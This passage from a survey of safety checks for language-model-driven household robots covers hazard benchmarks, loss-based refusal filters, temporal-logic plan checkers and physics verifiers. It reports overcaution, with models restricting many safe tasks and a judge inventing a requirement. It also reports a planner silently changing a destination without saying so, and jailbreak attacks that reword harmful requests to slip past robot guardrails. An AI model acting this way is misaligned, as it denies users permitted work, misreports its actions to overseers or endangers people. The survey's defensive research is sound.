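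That is probably an improvement, because large models are good at naming hazards from a written description. Jindal and colleagues tested this with ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark of semantic safety, which depends on what objects and situations mean as well as on distances and forces. Its 319 text scenarios come from American hospital injury reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from a grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the robot proposes to alert her. The model has to choose the most likely injury and its severity, then decide whether the action would reduce the risk and how severe the remaining danger would be.

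The leading models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) identified the type of injury in 92.3% of cases on average. They were less accurate at judging actions, with best scores of 74% for the effect of an action on the risk and 66% for the severity that remained. Accuracy at recognising risks was also lower with video than with text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

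SafeGate gives its model a written scene description, which is the format these models handle best. In a real home, a perception system has to produce that description and may leave out a detail that matters for safety. SafeGate also relies on the model to assess whether the robot can prevent a hazard. That task is closer to the questions about actions, on which scores were lower. Newer models have very likely improved on all of these figures.

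### Robot constitutions

Designers can also give the model general principles in plain language rather than formal templates. Google's AutoRT, a system for gathering robot training data, used an early "Robot Constitution" this way. OODA Loop describes it as a set of safety prompts, inspired by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, that told the language model to avoid tasks involving humans or animals. A household robot could hardly follow that rule because most of its useful tasks involve a person.

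*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes how to generate a robot's rules, or constitution, automatically from real-world data. It also introduced the original ASIMOV benchmark, which contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions drawn from real scenes and hospital injury reports. It reports that the best generated constitution gave the model an alignment rate of 84.3% on the benchmark, higher than with no constitution or a human-written one. The model still disagreed with the benchmark in roughly one case in six.

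A constitution can cover situations that no template describes, but the model both interprets and applies the rules, and no program checks the result. In another part of ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal and colleagues gave models written limits, such as a payload of 10 kg per arm, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, and the best of them had the most trouble with rules about the gripper's shape and type.

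Training can reduce such errors. Jindal and colleagues trained models on examples that included reasoning about the robot's limits before the answer, and the trained models outperformed every leading model they had tested. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the newer Google model also beats other frontier models at following safety instructions.

### Deriving the thresholds from the cost of errors

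SafeGate's designers chose the severity at which R1 applies. Derner's filter, CATWAY, calculates its thresholds from a table of losses instead. The robot's operator fills in the table to express how bad each error would be:

| Robot's action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

CATWAY estimates the probability of each condition and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. With these numbers, the robot executes a command when

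$$p_{\text{clear}} > 5p_{\text{ambiguous}} + 2p_{\text{infeasible}} + 18p_{\text{unsafe}}$$

and refuses it when $4p_{\text{infeasible}} + 5p_{\text{unsafe}} > 3$. In all other cases it asks. The weight of 18 is the loss from executing an unsafe command minus the loss from asking about it.

Suppose the filter gives the bottle command an 80% chance of being clear, 12% ambiguous, 3% infeasible and 5% unsafe. The expected loss is 1.69 for executing, 0.93 for asking and 3.56 for refusing, so the robot asks. If the command could only be clear or unsafe, the robot would execute it only when the chance of its being unsafe was below one in nineteen. An operator who considers injuries worse than this can raise the loss for executing an unsafe command above 20 without retraining anything. The robot would then ask more often but not refuse more often.

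Getting well-calibrated probabilities is difficult. CATWAY has the language model classify each command ten times and rate once how ambiguous, infeasible and risky it is. It combines these answers using a regression fitted to 432 labelled household commands. The ratings were essential because all ten classifications agreed for 74% to 98% of the commands, depending on the model. Without the ratings, CATWAY was so badly calibrated for two of the six model configurations that it never executed a clear command.

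Derner tested CATWAY with three small models, each with and without a short reasoning step. CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe commands in any configuration. It executed 72% of the clear household commands, compared with 92% for a simple prompt that had the model choose between executing, asking and refusing. But the simple prompt's average loss was higher (0.83 against 0.28) because it handled the other kinds of command worse.

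Derner also tried a cascade of three yes/no questions (is the command unsafe, infeasible or ambiguous?) modelled partly on SafeGate. Its average loss on household commands was 0.48, and it executed five unsafe commands across all the configurations. These results are weak evidence about SafeGate itself, because the cascade had no hazard matrix or templates. The comparison also favoured CATWAY, which learned from labelled examples, used eleven model calls to the cascade's three, and was scored on the losses it minimises. The tests used only written commands and scenes, with no robot.

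### From too little refusal to too much caution

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on scenes the models could see. The main part of the benchmark has 1,092 tasks, each pairing an image with an instruction. The model can proceed, refuse, ask for clarification, or proceed under constraints, for example by turning a knife's blade away from the person who will take it. To get full credit, it must choose the right response, identify the risk and propose a workable next step.

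Claude Opus 5.5 approved none of the harmful requests, and GPT-6 Astra approved 0.4%. But Claude Opus 5.5 restricted 49.2% of the tasks that were safe as they stood, and GPT-6 Astra restricted 41.7%. These figures include cases where the model went ahead with needless precautions as well as false blocks. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest share of decisions that were right in every respect, at only 56.1%. The choice of response alone was right in 72.6% of cases, whereas the majority answer of three experts who relabelled a sample matched the reference answer 94% of the time.

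Some smaller models built for robots were too permissive. MiMo-Embodied-7B restricted only 1.5% of the safe tasks but approved 25.2% of the harmful requests. Cui and colleagues then trained a small general model on 40,000 safety examples. It approved no harmful requests and restricted only 17.4% of the safe single-image tasks, but it restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks that unfolded over several images. All the images came from a video generator, so the scenes may be tidier than a real kitchen.

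The largest models refuse nearly all openly harmful commands, at least when nobody is trying to trick them. They still have trouble recognising when a request is ordinary and, when it isn't, choosing the precaution or question it needs.

### Deferring to a person

A clarifying question helps only if the answer adds information. Derner tested this with a scripted second round. When the robot asked about an ambiguous command, the reply resolved the ambiguity. In every other case the reply was "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." CATWAY still executed no unsafe commands, because it treated the reply as new evidence and decided again. A version that used only two model calls executed one unsafe command after the confirmation. SafeGate also repeats its analysis after an answer. A filter that took any "yes" as permission would leave the final decision to the person who issued the command, who may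 be a child, may not know what is in a bottle, or may want to cause harm.

Users who are questioned too often might soon start to confirm everything without thinking. At CATWAY's rate, a robot given twenty clear commands a day would question or refuse five or six of them. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends that evaluations report the number of clarifying questions, and none of the benchmarks it surveys measures whether robots fulfil real users' intentions over repeated sessions.

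Google's newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, covers part of the problem. According to Parada, it tests whether a reasoning model that directs a robot refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. These decisions come up throughout a task, so the robot may have to ask for help after it has started acting, for example after opening a fridge.

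### Harmless commands that lead to harm

Zhu and colleagues describe five categories of risk, only one of which is requests that the robot should refuse outright. Others include dangers that arise from the plan, from unexpected events and from earlier steps in a long task. Instructions can also reach a robot through what it sees, and a filter on the user's words does not check those.

The robot may also do something other than what the person asked. *OGAM* (2026) reports tests of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, on 87 generated instructions. An automatic check had labelled only one of them hazardous. In 43 runs, the model carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training instead of the one requested. Thirteen runs produced hazards that nobody had asked for. For example, when told to "put the rack in the stove", the robot switched the stove on and left it unattended.

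## Checking a learned planner's plan against written rules

A plan checker could stop a robot from switching on a stove that nobody mentioned if the planner lists this step and a rule forbids it. A program must be able to evaluate the rule, so rules are commonly written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes what may happen along a single sequence of steps.

### How a program checks a rule about order

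An LTL formula joins propositions, which are true or false at each step of a plan, with operators. The symbol `!` means "not", `&` means "and", and `->` means "if ... then". Other operators refer to time: `G` means "at every step", `F` means "at some step from now on", and `U` means "until". For example:

```
G !goto(balcony)               The robot never goes to the balcony.
F off(stove)                   The stove is off at some point.
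!lift(pan) U clear(counter)    The robot does not lift the pan
                               until the counter is clear.
```

The last formula is stricter than what most people would mean by the English sentence, because "until" in LTL requires the counter to become clear at some step. A plan that leaves both the pan and the clutter alone therefore breaks the rule.

For the hot pan, the rule is that the robot must never enter the child's area while it holds something hot:

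```
G (holding_hot -> !in_child_area)
```

Existing software can convert such a formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that moves between them as it reads a plan step by step. This automaton needs only two states, "kept" and "broken". It starts in "kept", moves to "broken" at the first step where the robot holds something hot in the child's area, and never returns to "kept".

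Suppose the scene model divides the kitchen into a stove area and a counter area, and the child is now standing in the counter area. The planner proposes four steps:

| Step | Action | Holding something hot? | In the child's area? | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `goto(stove_area)` | No | No | Kept |
| 2 | `grasp(pan)` | Yes | No | Kept |
| 3 | `goto(counter_area)` | Yes | Yes | Broken |
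| 4 | `place(pan)` | No | Yes | Broken |

The checker rejects the plan at step 3. The robot has put the pan down by the end of step 4, so a program that checked only the final situation against the rule would miss the violation. The automaton detects the violation because it stays in the "broken" state.

To fill in the middle columns, the program needs a description of what each action does and an up-to-date scene model. If the scene model doesn't mark the pan as hot, `holding_hot` stays false and the automaton accepts the plan. The check also relies on the child's position at planning time. A plan checker works on the proposed steps, but temporal logic can also govern commands during motion, as in the shield that Rodriguez et al. (2026) built for a four-legged robot.

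The check also needs a complete list of the plan's steps. A plan such as "search the flat until you find the child" has no fixed length, and what the robot does next depends on what it finds. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, found no way to represent plans that allows both complete checking before execution and unrestricted planning.

### How RoboGuard derives formulas from the scene

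A program can check `goto` commands only if the forbidden destination is specified, and for the pan rule that destination changes whenever the child moves. Ravichandran and colleagues' checker, RoboGuard, uses a second language model to write new formulas as the scene changes. A journal accepted their paper in February 2026.

The designer gives this second model a description of the robot and a few general rules, such as "do not harm others". While the robot works, the model also receives the current scene graph as text. It reasons step by step about what each rule implies in this scene and writes formulas whose propositions are the robot's actions. The model never receives the user's messages, so an attacker's prompt that gets the planner to produce a harmful plan does not reach it.

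For a robot with an arm, the pan rule might become:

```
G (grasp(pan) -> (!goto(counter_area) U place(pan)))
```

Under this formula, once the robot has grasped the pan, it must not go to the counter area until it has put the pan down. If the child walks over to the stove, the formula no longer protects anyone, and the model has to write a new one.

A conventional program then joins all the formulas with "and", builds an automaton from the result and runs the plan through it. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the plan goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise the program substitutes behaviour derived from the safety formulas alone. Ravichandran and colleagues say the goal is to follow the proposed plan as far as safety allows, but their simplified algorithm keeps or drops the whole plan. In the kitchen, the robot would keep the pan away from the child, but the formulas would not make it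 look for another free surface.

The paper proves that this program always returns a plan that satisfies the safety formulas, even if an attacker fully controls the planner. It does not prove that the formulas themselves are adequate. If the second model writes no formula about the child, the robot may still carry the pan straight to the counter. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on whether the inferred formulas match the designer's understanding of what is safe in that scene.

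The formulas also do not cover all of the robot's movement. In the researchers' function list, `goto` finds its own route to a destination. A formula that forbids `goto(hall)` rules out the hall as a destination, but it still allows a trip to the bedroom that passes through the hall. The software that picks the route would have to apply the same restriction.

### RoboGuard's own tests

Both the planner and the guard used GPT-4o. The guard had three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. The researchers wrote ten versions of each of seven kinds of harmful request and tried all 70 in three types of simulated environment, for a total of 210 trials per attack method.

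Without RoboGuard, the planner refused nearly all harmful requests when they were worded plainly. An automated attack that reworded them got the robot to carry out unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials. With RoboGuard, this fell to 2.3%. The rate was 5.2% when the attacking program also had access to the guard's formulas, its reasoning and the map, and could adapt to them. In trials on a physical wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped every attack based on 35 harmful requests.

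Because the automaton enforces whatever formulas it receives, the failures come from formulas that are missing or wrong. Ravichandran and colleagues traced them to complicated rules about timing and to objects with more than one use, such as a hammer that could serve as a weapon. The formulas also depend heavily on the second model's reasoning. In a separate test in simulated office buildings, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the researchers had the model write formulas without reasoning step by step, and to 25.7% when they also made its output more random.

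RoboGuard let the robot complete all of the safe tasks, which included inspecting a plant, counting chairs and finding a lost computer. These were easy cases because the robot had no reason to go near anything dangerous. But on the SafeGate benchmark by Obi and colleagues, RoboGuard blocked 21 of 83 safe commands.

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), which introduces a competing method called RuleGraph, also reports less favourable results for RoboGuard. It reran the 70-task benchmark with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite as the language model in every system. RoboGuard let through 10% of the attacks, a baseline that relied on a judge to assess a single plan let through 2.86%, and RuleGraph let through none. RoboGuard let through only five more attacks than the baseline, but the result illustrates that a provably correct automaton does not guarantee better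 protection than a simpler check if a model has to supply its formulas.

### Why RoboGuard and SELP approved unsafe commands

RoboGuard authorised 39 of the 100 unsafe commands on the SafeGate benchmark, and SELP authorised 26. These rates are much higher than the 2.3% failure rate, but the two evaluations used very different problems.

RoboGuard's own tests closely matched its rules, which Obi and colleagues describe as "pre-authored". For example, secretly watching someone breaks a rule about privacy, and driving into a person breaks a rule about physical harm. Hazards in the SafeGate benchmark often depend on details such as what a bottle contains or how old the recipient is. To block a robot from leaving a box at the top of the stairs, RoboGuard's model would have to infer from a rule as general as "do not harm others" that someone may trip over the box later.

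Rules about actions are poorly suited to delayed hazards like these, because every action in the plan can be harmless. RoboGuard authorised 28 of Obi and colleagues' 30 simulated scenarios, including all ten in which the danger appears only after the task. A temporal formula can require that no box be on the stairs at the end of a plan, but a person or a model must first identify the need for that rule.

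Missing information caused the other complete failure. An automaton can only accept or reject a plan. If the scene model does not record what is in the bottle, no formula mentions the contents, and the automaton accepts the plan to deliver it. SafeGate deferred its decision on 21 benchmark commands so that a person could supply missing information. RoboGuard authorised 15 of those commands and SELP authorised 16.

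SELP takes its constraints from the user's command. It translates the command into logic several times, groups the logically equivalent translations, and keeps the largest group. It then restricts the planner's output to match that translation. This suits an instruction such as "go to the kitchen, but stay out of the bathroom on the way". But SELP assumes that the user is asking for something safe, and a command such as "bring the bottle to the person" contains no constraint to translate.

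None of this explains why SELP blocked more unsafe commands than RoboGuard despite having less information. The reason may be that constraints drawn from each command fit it better than a few general rules do, but the experiments don't test this.

The benchmark also scored each system on whether it authorised a command, while RoboGuard is mainly meant to replace bad plans. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that adversarial requests bypassed RoboGuard in 82.05% of cases but led to a hazard in only 23.85%, and attributes the difference to RoboGuard's replanning.

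### Explaining a rejection so that the planner can repair the plan

In the pan example, a bare rejection gives the planner no basis for choosing an alternative, so it might propose a different grasp and the same route. If the checker reports that step 3 takes a hot object into the child's area, the planner can have the robot return the pan to the stove or set it on a surface elsewhere.

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) presented an early system of this kind, the Safety Chip, as an add-on for existing language-model planners. A designer writes a rule in English, a language model translates it into LTL, and a person who can read LTL confirms the formula. The paper cites research showing that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one. An automaton tests each action before the robot takes it. When an action would break a rule, the system blocks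 it and adds an explanation to the planner's prompt.

In one example, the planner has to get the robot to a toilet and proposes walking to the bathroom. The explanation it receives is that the robot must enter the living room first. The planner then proposes the living room, and the second explanation is that the robot must enter the bedroom before the living room. The next plan goes through the bedroom, the living room and the bathroom in the right order.

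When a robot's actions are checked one at a time, every step can be approved and the robot can still end up unable to reach its goal. For example, it might be allowed to pick up a hot pan, then find that every possible next step is forbidden. To avoid this, *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) has the planner write a complete plan, checks all of it, and requests a completely new plan if any step fails.

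SafePilot also handles rules that have little to do with time. It translates rules about order into LTL, and rules about objects and their properties into first-order logic, which can express rules such as "the arm must be empty before it picks up any block". An expert reviews each translation, and the language model tries again until the expert approves. The program Spot then checks the plan against the LTL rules, and the program Z3 checks it against the others.

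In one test problem, a driver must reach cities F and G on a road map, visiting C and D before G. The model's first route is A, B, C, B, F, G, which skips D. SafePilot returns the route to the model along with the rule it breaks. The model's next route detours through E to D and passes every check.

Xu and colleagues tested SafePilot on 50 such navigation problems and 50 problems in which a robot arm rearranges blocks. It solved more of them than a version that only told the model its plan was invalid. It solved fewer as the number of blocks grew, even though it can divide a hard task into smaller ones. If the model has not produced a valid plan after a set number of attempts, SafePilot reports failure. It therefore guarantees that any plan it returns satisfies the approved rules, but not that it will return one. The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, and current models would probably need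 less help with puzzles of this size.

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes VIRF, a system that gives the planner more detailed feedback. Its rules form an ontology, a formal vocabulary of objects and properties with statements about how they relate. A reasoning program can use these to derive facts that nobody entered. For example, it can combine "the pot is metal" with "the microwave is on" and conclude that there is a risk of sparks. The planner receives this chain of reasons rather than only the number of the rule it broke.

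VIRF can return "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". It treats a fact missing from its records as unknown, whereas many planning systems treat it as false, so a pan without the entry "hot" counts as cold. When a missing fact affects the verdict, VIRF asks the user, adds the answer to its knowledge and checks the plan again. RoboGuard and SELP lacked this third response on the SafeGate benchmark.

Wu and colleagues tested VIRF on SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks:

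| System | Plans with a hazardous action | Tasks completed | Safe tasks wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| Planner with the rules in its prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
| VIRF, rejecting without explanation | 0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| VIRF, with explanations | 0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

The last two rows use the same logic but different feedback. Explanations raised the completion rate by about 14 percentage points without letting any hazardous action through, and the planner needed only 1.1 corrections on average. VIRF still rejected one safe task in five. Putting the rules in the planner's prompt also worked surprisingly well, which suggests that much of the original danger arose because the planner didn't have the rules.

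The choice of rules mattered more than the explanations. A language model had drafted 92 of the formal statements from safety documents in two days, citing the supporting sentences for each, and an expert had approved them. With only document-based rules, 11.0% of plans contained a hazardous action, hardly better than with no checker. With only manually written rules, the figure was 1.0%. Wu and colleagues point out that the documents cover dangers such as food contamination and chemicals, which the benchmark omits, so those rules had little chance to help. A household could instead contain many hazards that its rules do not cover.

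The zero in the table also depends on perfect information about the scene, because the researchers gave VIRF hand-checked facts to test its logic by itself. VIRF's own perception system was 76.3% accurate on 30 scenes. When the researchers added contradictions, such as an object listed as both plastic and metal, VIRF detected each one and generated a question. The same check would not find a hot pan that the scene model lists as cold, because that error creates no contradiction.

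Nguyen's *VerAct* provides evidence for keeping the check outside the language model. In VerAct, a language model proposes each action and a symbolic program decides whether it is allowed. In 28,080 episodes with four language models, it succeeded 80.1% of the time and never violated a constraint. Having language models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%, mostly because they confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors. A conventional program avoids these kinds of mistakes. However, the examples concern medication limits, financial thresholds and operating procedures, where the relevant facts are often numbers in a record. A kitchen robot must use its sensors to determine whether a pan is hot before a program can apply a rule about hot pans.

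### Errors in translating ordinary language into logic

All of these robot checkers depend on a formal version of somebody's safety rule. They differ in where it comes from and whether a person sees it before the robot relies on it:

| Checker | Source of the formal rules | Expert review | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip | A model translates the designer's sentences | Yes | Block the action, explain and ask for another |
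| SafePilot | A model translates the user's rules | Yes | Name the failing step and rule, then ask for a new plan |
| VIRF | A model drafts rules from documents; people add others | Yes | Explain the chain of causes, then ask for a new plan |
| RoboGuard | A model applies general rules to the current scene | No | Substitute a safe plan |

RoboGuard's formulas change with the scene, so an expert would have to review them while the robot works. The other checkers' formulas stay fixed during operation, which makes expert review practical but leaves the checkers less able to handle unforeseen situations.

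Formulas can contain errors that are hard to spot. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) examined 112 requirements from two aerospace systems and found that GPT-4o usually picked out the right propositions but had trouble combining them. In a requirement about inertial navigation, it treated "unless" as "not" rather than "until a condition occurs". It also left out an "if ... then" relationship, and its later attempts built on the mistake.

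Newer models do better, at least when a sentence clearly separates the trigger, the response and the period in which the rule applies. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that they often translated such requirements correctly within a few attempts. On one requirement, though, models repeatedly wrote the "if ... then" in the wrong direction. In a kitchen, that mistake could look like this:

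```
Intended:   G (lift(pan) -> lid_on(pan))
Reversed:   G (lid_on(pan) -> lift(pan))
```

The intended rule forbids the robot from lifting the pan without its lid. Under the reversed rule, a robot that never puts the lid on can lift the pan any number of times, because the "if" part is never true. The checker would approve the plans that the designer wanted to stop, and the formula would look almost right at a glance.

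Automatic tests of the formula catch few of these errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translator whose output had correct syntax 93.7% of the time. Its verification step also tested whether any sequence of events could satisfy the formula and whether the formula was trivial. Of all outputs, 86.2% passed but only 27.8% had the intended meaning, so at least two-thirds of the formulas that passed were wrong. GPT-4o, given five examples, produced the intended meaning 14.7% of the time. These were demanding translations that depended on context, and many household rules are simpler.

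Generating several translations and taking a vote helps considerably. In *NEXUS*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 50 unsafe household tasks, using reference formulas they had written by hand. A single translation by GPT-4 had a syntax error in 19.65% of cases and scored 61.42% for similarity of meaning. SELP's voting method eliminated the syntax errors and scored 82.48%. NEXUS, which also has the model describe each danger in several ways before translating, scored 88.27%.

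Better formulas made the robot much safer. When the researchers used each method's formulas in the same planning system, the system refused 42.14% of the unsafe tasks with single translations, 75.91% with SELP's formulas and 89.30% with NEXUS's. Voting works best against random errors. If a model consistently misreads "unless", most of its translations will contain the same mistake and the vote will select the wrong formula.

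NEXUS also stores its formulas for later tasks. When a language model classifies an action as dangerous, the system turns the danger into a general rule, such as never pouring liquid on electronics, and from then on the planner discards any plan that breaks it. This saves time and lets the robot build up rules that nobody wrote in advance. But no expert reviews them, so one bad translation could block a harmless action, or fail to block a dangerous one, in every later task.

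Accuracy scores from different papers are hard to compare, partly because some sentences have more than one reasonable meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) counts a formula as correct if it is logically equivalent to the expected one. It notes that an earlier evaluation accepted only the meaning an expert had intended, even where the sentence allowed another. Such strict scoring can understate how well a model understands language, but it is more relevant to a robot, which will enforce a single reading. LTLGuard improves small models by forcing their output to follow LTL's grammar and showing them relevant examples.

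The propositions can also cause errors when the operators are right. SafePilot's rule for the road map is

```
G (!g U (c & d))
```

where `c`, `d` and `g` mean that the driver has already reached cities C, D and G. If a programmer instead defined them as "the driver is in that city now", `c` and `d` could never be true together, and the same formula would reject every route. Names have to match the scene model as well. In an illustration by Yang and colleagues, the instruction not to pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge becomes a formula about `salmon` and `freezer`. A robot that puts the fish in the fridge, as instructed, would still not be allowed to touch the pie.

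An expert can find mistakes like these by reading the formula next to the list of propositions, but a family that wants to add a rule about its own kitchen is unlikely to have an expert to ask. Yang and colleagues suggest a dialogue in which the robot asks an untrained user questions until it is very likely to have understood the rule, but they leave that to future work.

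## Checking whether a plan is physically possible and safe in the scene

A plan can satisfy every written rule and still require something the robot cannot do, such as lifting a pan that is too heavy for its arm. A physics verifier uses the scene model to look for such problems before the robot moves. It makes sense to run the checks that need the least computation first, because a plan that fails one of them does not need to be simulated.

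| Check | Input | Verdict | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions and effects | The planned steps and the scene model's symbols | Pass, or the first step that cannot start | Distances, shapes and weights |
| Geometry | The arm's dimensions and joint limits, the objects' shapes and positions | A grasp and a collision-free path, or the reason the search failed | Weight, grip and undetected objects |
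| Forces and simulation | The same, plus masses, friction and contents | Predicted overloads, slips, falls and spills | Errors in those values and in the simulator |
| Learned prediction | Camera images and proposed motor commands | A risk score, or a ranking of several candidates | Facts that the sensors do not reveal, situations unlike the training data |

### Preconditions and effects

A program can represent an action by its preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and its effects, which should hold once it ends. The program checks the first step's preconditions against the scene model, updates a copy of the model with the step's effects, and moves on to the next step.

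*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) describes a system that turns a robot's scene graph into a simulated room and tests plans there. In the simulation, a robot needs a free hand to pick up an object or open a door, so a plan to put a mug in the fridge fails if a one-armed robot picks up the mug before opening the fridge. In a study with 93 participants, videos of the simulated runs improved participants' predictions of such failures by up to 18%.

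When a step fails, PerceptTwin sends the planner an error message. If every step runs, a second language model, the judge, compares the room before and after and reports whether the result is correct and safe. With up to five rounds of feedback, the share of successful plans rose from 24% to 88% for GPT-5 and from 0% to 12% for the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. The judge flagged a plan that used a knife about 0.75 metres from a person. It also rejected two plans for a tower of blocks on the grounds that the tower belonged inside a box, a requirement with no basis in the instruction.

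*Physical Agentic AI* (2026) reports a test that sent identical plans through two versions of a system to isolate the effect of a strict check. The version without enforcement wrongly sent 9 of 35 steps to the robot, and the version with enforcement wrongly sent none. But such a check confirms only that a step is possible. When a planner with a full list of valid places was asked to carry a cube to a nonexistent rooftop helipad, it chose the drop-off point instead without reporting the change, and a check for valid names would accept that choice.

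The program also assumes that each action has its stated effect. In simulated tests in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026), grasping and cutting each failed half the time, and the robot could detect these failures only by checking the result. *SIMMER* (2026) criticises planners that notice problems only when a precondition fails during execution, since an action can create a hazard without blocking the next step. Having the language model reason through the consequences beforehand significantly reduced these hidden failures.

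### Joining symbolic steps to geometry

A symbolic check accepts `place(pan)` if the counter is clear, even if a shelf stops the arm from getting there. Task and motion planning searches for the steps and the movements together:

1. A task planner proposes a sequence of actions, such as grasping the pan, carrying it and putting it down.
2. For each action, the software chooses a grip on the handle, a position for the pan, and joint angles that put the gripper in the right place.
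3. A motion planner looks for a path between these arm positions that avoids collisions and stays within the joint limits.
4. If it finds none, the software tries other grips and positions, and eventually another sequence of actions.

The choices in a plan depend on each other. Suppose the robot can grip the handle from above or from the side. Gripping from above works at the stove, but the arm would then hit the shelf over the counter. Gripping from the side works in both places if the robot first moves a kettle. The verifier therefore has to check the whole sequence, as SafePilot does when it checks plans against written rules.

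*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes tests of a system called Text2Motion on tabletop tasks. In these tests, methods that chose each step without planning the geometry of the whole sequence completed many sub-goals but very rarely the full task.

When the search fails in the two-armed system presented in *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025), the motion planner reports the failed action, the arm involved and the collision or the object out of reach. A vision-language model then adds a constraint to the symbolic problem, for example:

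```
(CanNotReach a_bot, knife, knife_holder)
```

The task planner can now give the knife to the other arm.

Geometric checks can reject feasible plans and accept unsafe ones. Many motion planners search by sampling possible arm positions, so a plan rejected because the search ran out of time may still have a valid path (a false block). An accepted path avoids only the obstacles in the scene model, so the robot may still hit an object missing from it. *LLM-GROP* (2025) chooses between plans using a trained network's estimates of which movements are feasible, which adds the network's own errors.

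### Forces and payload

Even a clear path is no use if the arm cannot carry the load. The torque, or turning force, that a joint needs to hold an object still is

$$\tau = m \, g \, r$$

where $m$ is the object's mass, $g$ is 9.81 m/s² and $r$ is the horizontal distance from the joint. This leaves out the weight of the arm. Suppose the robot holds the pan 0.8 m from a joint with a limit of 25 N·m:

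| Contents of the pan | Total mass | Torque needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 kg | 19.6 N·m | Pass |
| 1.5 kg of water | 4.0 kg | 31.4 N·m | Fail |

The calculation is right in both cases, but the verdict depends on the mass in the scene model, and a camera that views the pan from the side may not show the water. If the scene model lists the pan as empty when it holds more than about 0.7 kg of water, the verifier approves a lift that overloads the joint.

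The formula also assumes that the arm holds still. Accelerating the pan upwards takes more torque, so even the empty pan exceeds the limit if the arm accelerates it at more than about 2.7 m/s². Water also sloshes, and the pan may tilt or slip in the gripper. To predict these effects, a verifier needs a physics simulator, which calculates the motion of every object in small time steps.

*SIMPACT* (2025) builds a simulation from a camera view of the scene. Software segments the objects in the image and reconstructs their shapes, and a vision-language model selects a physics engine suited to rigid, stiff but deformable, or soft objects. The simulation needs a mass, friction value and centre of mass for each rigid object. The robot's planner then uses the simulation to predict the effects of its actions and improve them before carrying them out.

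PerceptTwin took about five minutes to reconstruct a scene of roughly 30 objects using a library of 3D models, and about an hour when it generated new models from images. Its simulated knives and stoves change state only in text, so a successful simulated run provides little evidence about forces or spills.

Even a detailed simulator is an approximation. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a simulation benchmark, lists contact, friction and soft objects as sources of error, and notes that its simulated people don't behave as unpredictably as real ones. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) concludes that a simulator's result guarantees nothing until someone has measured the simulator's error against real outcomes. For the pan, that would mean comparing predicted and actual spills over many lifts.

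### Predicting the outcome with a learned model

A learned world model predicts what will happen after an action, either as video or as a compact numerical description called a latent state. It learns to predict from recordings, so nobody has to enter a friction value for every object. It can also check the output of a vision-language-action model, where there are no preconditions to test because the output has no named steps.

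Fan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamAvoid*, tested whether predicted video helps a general model to recognise a movement that will fail. They recorded a robot trying to plug in a charger 40 times, with 22 failures. Gemini 3.6 Flash then had to predict each outcome from the moments before contact and the planned movement, which it received in one of three forms:

| Form of the planned movement | Failures it missed (of 22) | Successes it called failures (of 18) |
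|---|---|---|
| Joint positions as text | 0 | 17 |
| Gripper positions as text | 2 | 11 |
| Video from a world model | 6 | 2 |

With joint positions, the model predicted failure almost every time, so it would be useless as a verifier. With video, the false-block rate fell from 94% to 11%, but the false-accept rate, the share of failing movements that the model approved, rose from zero to 27%. If a failure means spilled oil, the rise in false accepts may matter more than the drop in false blocks. These rates are rough because there were so few attempts.

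The full DreamAvoid system makes predictions only at critical moments, such as just before a plug meets a socket. The robot's usual model proposes eight short movements, a world model generates a video of each, and another network scores the expected progress. The robot then carries out the highest-scoring movement. On four delicate tasks with a real robot, with 40 trials each, success rose from 48.8% to 72.5%. Choosing at random among varied candidates gave only 45.0%, so the scoring was essential. Fan and colleagues also found that a world model trained only on successes can be too optimistic, and that adding failures and near-failures to its training raised success by 5.6 percentage points.

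*VeriSpace* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also chooses among eight candidates, but without generating video. Its verifier combines a colour image with depth measurements, reasons about the positions of the gripper and objects, and scores each candidate. On four simulated tasks, it raised the success rate from 37% to 55% for OpenVLA and from 57% to 60.5% for the stronger π0-FAST. Without depth measurements, OpenVLA's gain fell from 18 percentage points to 5.

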